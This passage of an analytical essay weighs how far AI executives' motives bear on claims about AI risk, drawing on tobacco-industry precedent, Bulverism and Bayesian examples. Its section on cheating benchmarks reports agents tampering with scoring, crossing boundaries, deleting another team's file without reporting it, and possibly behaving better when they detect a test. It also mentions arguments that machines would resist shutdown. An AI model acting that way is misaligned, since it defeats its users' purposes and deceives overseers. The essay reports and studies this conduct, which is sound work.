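| Had conclusions that agreed with their results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies favour a drug, we should expect about 64 out of 100 company-funded ones to do so. This is a moderate bias. We would expect about 50 of those 64 favourable results even at the independent rate, so a reader who ignored all 64 would discard a lot of good evidence.

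The result on harms is the most relevant to an argument about danger, but it is the least certain. It comes from only four papers, and its confidence interval includes the possibility of no difference.

Cochrane's reviewers found that company-funded studies did about as well as others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). The bias must therefore enter in ways those checks don't catch. Medical Xpress (2017) lists several possibilities, including the choice of question, the study design, the omission of unfavourable results, and "spin" in the conclusions. AI companies do much of the safety testing of their own models, and honest employees could bias those tests in the same ways.

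### Who showed that the products were harmful

Evidence of motive explained why the tobacco companies deceived people, and evidence of what they knew established the fraud, but neither was needed to show that smoking kills. The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. A medical journal article confirmed the link in 1950, and the Surgeon General's report followed in 1964.

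Kessler's (2006) ruling in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* first sets out the scientific evidence that smoking causes disease, then separately examines what the companies privately recognised. If she had found that every executive honestly believed the 1954 advertisement, just as many smokers would have died. Scientists likewise established global warming by measuring temperatures and studying the atmosphere, without needing Exxon's memos.

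"Light" cigarettes are a partial exception. Smokers who switched to them puffed more often, inhaled more deeply and covered the ventilation holes with their fingers, so they took in as much tar as before. The D.C. Circuit cites evidence that for some time the companies understood this better than regulators or public health experts did, so their private papers were evidence about the product as well as about their honesty. An AI company may similarly know things about an unreleased model that nobody outside has been able to test. The company's test results would be better evidence of the danger than Brockman's diary is, so it matters that Anthropic removed so much evidence from METR's report.

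### How far the comparison with AI holds

Tobacco and oil companies made more money if people thought their products were safe. *The science of spin* describes the same pattern among makers of asbestos, opioids and the insecticide DDT, and in the National Football League's response to evidence of brain injuries.

Some AI leaders do the opposite. In a television interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make decisions about AI. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one", and called for more regulation (Fortune, 2025).

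| | Tobacco companies | ExxonMobil | AI companies that warn of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders told the public | The harm is unproven | The science is too uncertain | The danger is real |
| What is known of private views | Smoking causes disease | Company scientists projected substantial warming | Similar to public views, or more worried |
| Who established the harm | Medical researchers | Climate scientists, including the company's | Nobody can measure it yet |
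| Which message paid | Reassurance | Reassurance | Disputed |

These precedents therefore give us more reason to distrust reassurances than warnings. They apply well to Jensen Huang's remark that AI is no different from microwaves, since Nvidia would lose sales if governments restricted AI. They would also apply to a company's claim that its chatbot is safe for children. A company that warns about superintelligence may still play down the faults of a product it already sells, because customers can sue over those faults. A critic looking for the kind of deceit the tobacco industry practiced should compare an AI company's claims about the safety of its products with its own test results.

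The comparison is less helpful to AI leaders in another respect. Doctors could count lung cancers, so the tobacco companies' denials were bound to look worse as the evidence grew. Amodei told CBS News that some of his concerns "just can be verified now" but that others depend on the future. Extinction is one of the latter, so if a company exaggerated that danger, outsiders would find the exaggeration much harder to disprove than the tobacco companies' denials.

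### When alarm pays

Even the tobacco companies sometimes profited from fear. They promoted low-tar cigarettes as "health reassurance" brands, which sold because smokers were afraid of cigarettes in general and thought these were safer. An AI company could do the same by warning that AI is dangerous and presenting its own model as the safe one. Anthropic's reputation for safety probably attracts some customers this way.

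Admitting a danger can help a company that has something else to sell. Philip Morris International, which sells heated tobacco as well as cigarettes, backed the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* treats the foundation as a modern example of the industry manufacturing ignorance, even though its name implies that people should stop smoking.

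An admission can also reduce a company's legal trouble and still be true. The cigarette maker Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and it cooperated with governments that were suing its competitors. Kessler found Liggett unlikely to break the law again and exempted it from the orders she gave the other manufacturers.

Companies may also acknowledge a problem in order to control the solution. A 1989 planning document for a British tobacco company shows that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels did not work. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, companies promoted the agreements anyway, to avoid binding laws and gain access to governments. An AI company could use a warning and a voluntary safety promise in the same way.

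Warnings about AI could also benefit AI companies by making the technology sound powerful to investors, or by leading to rules that hurt smaller competitors. A warning is least likely to benefit the company when the speaker asks for something that would badly hurt its business, such as a binding limit on its best models. By that standard, Anthropic's support for SB 53 looks unlike the tobacco industry's voluntary agreements, because SB 53 is a law. The draft bill that would have overridden SB 53 looks rather more like those agreements.

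## How much a speaker's motives should change one's view of the risk

Judge Kessler had to decide what tobacco executives believed because she was trying a fraud case. Whether AI could kill everyone is a question about the technology, and an AI executive's beliefs are only one piece of evidence about it. The executive's motives matter more when we have to take their word for a claim than when we can check it ourselves.

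### Taking someone's word and following an argument

The logician Douglas Walton, who wrote *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), thought that attacking a speaker is sometimes reasonable, though logic textbooks often treat any such attack as a fallacy. A lawyer who shows that a witness owes the defendant money gives the jury a good reason to trust the witness less, because the jurors didn't see the crime and have only the witness's word. In one of Walton's examples, a parent explains the medical evidence against smoking to a child, who replies, "But you smoke yourself." The child may fairly wonder whether the parent means it, but would be wrong to reject the medical evidence, because it doesn't depend on what the parent does.

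AI leaders who warn about AI while building it are in much the same position as that parent. Swoboda and colleagues report that Timnit Gebru questions the credibility of people who switched from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. It is reasonable to doubt their sincerity, but that doubt isn't evidence about whether the dangers exist.

When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, he was giving testimony that outsiders can't check against the company's files, so his interests matter to how far we should believe him. Anyone can look for a flaw in Häggström's argument that a machine with almost any goal would have reasons to resist being switched off, so his interests don't affect whether the conclusion follows. Many claims about AI combine testimony and argument, as when a company publishes a test result but not the test.

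C. S. Lewis, the author of the Narnia books, named the fallacy "Bulverism" in an essay of the 1940s. He imagined a boy called Ezekiel Bulver, who hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Ezekiel's mother replies that his father says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that there is no need to refute an opponent, since one can assume he is wrong and explain how he became so silly. In a passage reprinted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis argued that one should prove an opponent mistaken before looking for the causes of the mistake.

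Lewis gave the example of a man who has done his accounts and believes he has plenty of money in the bank. A friend who suspects wishful thinking has to check the arithmetic, because studying the man's psychology can't show whether he is right. If the arithmetic is wrong, the man's wishes may then explain the mistake.

A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes the essay's further point that Bulverists think their opponents' beliefs have only causes, while their own have reasons. Sacks attributes Amodei's warnings to Anthropic's interest in regulation, but he presumably thinks his own opposition to regulation is based on the arguments rather than his investments.

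Lewis's example works because the friend can see the figures. If the man refused to show them and asked for a loan, his honesty would matter a great deal. AI companies often hold evidence about their models that nobody else has seen, so their honesty matters in the same way.

### From a statement to a belief, and from a belief to a fact

Suppose an insider warns that AI could kill everyone. To decide how much weight to give her warning, we have to estimate how likely she is to believe it and how likely it is to be true if she does.

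Suppose a speaker is as likely to be sincere as insincere. Suppose also that 90% of sincere people in her position would give a warning that requires no sacrifice, and that 60% of insincere people would give it too. Out of 100 sincere and 100 insincere people, 90 and 60 would give the warning. If she gives it, the chance that she is sincere is 90 out of 150, or 60%, so the warning is only weak evidence of her sincerity.

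A warning is much stronger evidence of sincerity when the speaker gives up something valuable to issue it, as Coxon did with his unvested shares. Suppose 10% of sincere people would do this, but only 0.5% of insincere people would. If we again start from even odds, the chance that a speaker who does it is sincere rises to 10 out of 10.5, or about 95%.

Now suppose we had put the chance that the danger is real at 10%. Suppose also that insiders would come to believe in it 70% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it weren't. Even if we were certain that she believed her warning, the chance that the danger is real would rise only to about 16%:

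(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 0.07 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.16

The increase is small because so many insiders would believe in the danger even if it didn't exist. This is plausible because people who already think AI is very important are more likely to join an AI company, and they then hear the same arguments from colleagues. If insiders were better judges, and believed in the danger 90% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the same certainty about her sincerity would raise our estimate from 10% to 50%. Evidence about insiders' judgement would therefore be more useful than further proof of their honesty.

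We can also do the whole calculation at once. The starting chance that she believes in the danger must then be 43%, which follows from the 10%, 70% and 40%.

| What we learn about the insider | Chance that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| She gave a free warning | 11% |
| She gave a costly one | 16% |
| She certainly believes in the danger | 16% |
| She would have given the warning whatever she believed | 10% |
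| She certainly does not believe in the danger | 5% |

If the speaker would have given the warning whatever she believed, we should ignore it, which leaves our estimate at 10%. If a critic proves that a warning was advertising, someone who had gone up to 16% because of it should go back to 10%, but no lower, because the proof isn't evidence against the danger.

The last row is an exception, but it requires evidence of what the speaker believes, which a motive for exaggerating does not provide. If a private memo showed that an informed insider thought the danger was nonsense, we should lower our estimate, because her opinion is some evidence about the risk.

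A second believer would raise the estimate from 16% to about 25%, but only if she reached her conclusion independently, which colleagues at one company rarely do. This is one reason to prefer surveys of researchers at many institutions to another post from Anthropic.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. A reader who ignores Jensen Huang's reassurances because Nvidia sells AI chips should keep their estimate of the risk at 10%, not raise it.

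### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

To learn much more about the risk, a reader has to look at the arguments. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. They then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other guests. The two conclusions were incompatible in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs.

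For those pairs, they looked for root disagreements, meaning ones that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else. They compared these with the kinds of premise the speakers used:

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A network of good AIs would make failures recoverable | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
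| Factual | Past technologies led people to develop countermeasures | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction would be unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides mostly disagree about what AI will do and how it works, and much less about what would be good. If optimists didn't mind extinction, we would expect more disagreement about values. But this is weak evidence about their motives, because few podcast guests would admit to not minding extinction. Koçak and colleagues tried to recover premises that speakers left unstated, but they make no claim about anyone's private reasoning.

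Their sample also includes only people one podcaster chose to interview. The language models that did the sorting came from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, which all have a stake in the subject. But two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, and the team released its prompts and code.

Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, but they disagree about the risk. LeCun argues that catastrophic risks are overstated because AI will improve gradually, breakthroughs will spread quickly, and people have always developed countermeasures to new technology. He expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligence forever. He says this would require extremely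 complex software to run without a single bug for a century or more, and an error that caused extinction could not be corrected.

A reader can find gaps in both arguments without knowing anything about either man's finances. LeCun's history of countermeasures consists of dangers that people survived, so it can't show that people would survive every danger. A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand is good, but the same failure rate would be disastrous against an attack that needs to succeed only once. Yampolskiy's argument shows at most that safety can't be guaranteed. Nobody can guarantee that an aircraft won't crash either, and people still fly. To show that disaster is probable, he needs to show that serious failures are likely and that even one of them could be fatal.

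Evidence could partly settle the disagreement about speed. LeCun's case is stronger if developers find and fix each new fault before the next big increase in capability, and weaker if AI begins to improve itself. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback, thinks it might. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that if AI fully automated AI research, the following six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade. He calls the existing evidence for this "very uncertain".

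### A measurement of cheating

One argument Koçak and colleagues found among the optimists is that people design AI, so it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. If designers reliably got what they designed, AI agents would do their assigned tasks without cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan on 1 December 2026, measures how often they cheat, among other things.

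*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test that gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

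OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the twenty models tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the models with the lowest rates may be partly luck, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

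Every company named here has a model that sometimes cheats, which is evidence against the idea that designers simply get what they design. The figures also give optimists some support. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Anthropic's earlier Opus 5, which cheated in 14.1% of runs, and this suggests that developers can reduce the problem. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Deleting the wrong file is also very different from taking over the world, so the figures bear on one premise of the argument for extinction risk but not on most of the others.

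Gray Swan has interests too. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, some of whom may care about their ranking. Its co-founder Zico Kolter leads the safety and security committee of OpenAI's board, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026). That committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Dmytro Syzov's report on the same board appointment on InternetUA (2026). OpenAI's models took the first four places in the cheating test.

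Rejecting the ranking for that reason would be Bulverism, but checking it makes sense. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also publishes its results for each model and environment under an open licence, so anyone can see whether OpenAI's lead depends on a few scenarios. But outsiders can't rerun the test, because Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train their models on them. Gray Swan could let a competing evaluator rerun the test in confidence, or publish old items once it has replaced them.

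In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, by contrast, Efroni (2026) released all the test environments and records of what the agents did. Efroni planted loopholes in the tasks so that software could detect whether an agent had used one. Others can check all the released material, but developers can also train on it.

Gray Swan's general finding that cheating is common is supported by results from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that doesn't sell evaluations to the companies. The institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, it ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks. Three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs, and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%. The results don't confirm Gray Swan's ranking, because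 the institute tested older models on different tasks.

### Questions on which motives do matter

Motives are weak evidence about whether a superintelligence would be controllable, but several other decisions depend on them:

- Whether to trust a promise. Nobody can test in advance whether Amodei would keep his promise to stop if Anthropic decided that safe AI was impossible, so his past conduct and what stopping would cost him are the best evidence there is.
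- Who should hold oversight. A person with a stake in the result should not be the only one who checks it, however honest they are.
- Legal fault. The *Model Penal Code*'s grades of blame depend on what an executive intended or knew.
- How a firm will act under pressure. A company's priorities show most clearly when safety conflicts with something else it wants.

Evaluators' independence is already in dispute. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI systems, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. It had carried out no paid evaluations. The disclosure lets readers judge the conflict of interest, but a group that gets over a third of its income from these donors might still hesitate to offend them.

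Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the evaluators' shared standard, which Transluce's policy follows, has many loopholes. He says the employment check misses recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting and pending job offers. An evaluator may also worry that the company won't invite them back after a harsh report. These are good reasons to change who does evaluations or who pays for them, but they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

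OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026. Associated Press' *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026) reports that the company accused them of a "breach of trust", and that they had accused it of putting its corporate interests before safety. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, the fired researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, deny being the source of a press leak. They say they followed the working norms of the time, which encouraged safety staff to consult outside experts, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to do so.

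Outsiders can't easily tell which side is right about the dismissals, because each has an interest in making itself look good. But if the researchers are right that OpenAI's staff are afraid, those staff may be slower to report the next problem, whether or not the company meant to silence anyone.

Motives can affect the risk itself, because the chance of a catastrophe depends partly on how hard superintelligence is to control and partly on how carefully people build it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that control is very hard, and that if it is, a careful company would fail 30% of the time and a careless one 60%. The risk is then 9% with a careful company and 18% with a careless one. So if an AI company puts money before safety, that is a reason to be more worried, unless the technology is harmless or care makes no difference. Some critics instead use the charge of greed to dismiss the danger.

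### Readers who cannot judge the technical claims

Lewis's advice to work through the sum depends on the listener being able to do it. Most people can't tell whether training gives a model the goals its makers intended, so judging the speakers may seem to be their only option.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of each one's competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Walton also treated motive as one test among several, recommending that people ask whether an expert is personally reliable, whether the claim falls within the expert's field, and whether there is evidence behind it.

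Someone who relied on motives alone would struggle to reach any conclusion about AI risk, because people on both sides have interests at stake. Amodei has shares in Anthropic, LeCun runs an AI company, Sacks invests in start-ups, and Yudkowsky and Soares have written a book. If she disregards all of them, she is left with her earlier view, which she still needs a reason to hold. People who dismiss every warning and conclude that there is no danger have usually assumed that the risk was zero to begin with.

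Laypeople can also follow more of the argument than the objection implies. They don't need training in computer science to see why a spam filter is a poor comparison for a threat that needs to succeed only once, or to notice when one side keeps ignoring the other's best point.

Track records are harder to use, because the most alarming forecasts are hard to judge when nothing happens. Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the following year and 15% over three years. That implies a 96% chance of a safe first year, so a safe year would provide almost no evidence about whether he was right. It would be more useful to ask him and his critics to forecast something that can soon be checked, such as how often next year's agents will cheat.

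Christiano now sits on the same OpenAI committee as Kolter, so readers have reason to check what he says about the company. He himself asks people to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". A layperson can't verify these alone, but she can ask who ran a test, who paid for it, and whether anyone else has repeated it. Similarly, a patient who can't read a scan can ask for a second radiologist, preferably one who hasn't heard the first one's opinion.
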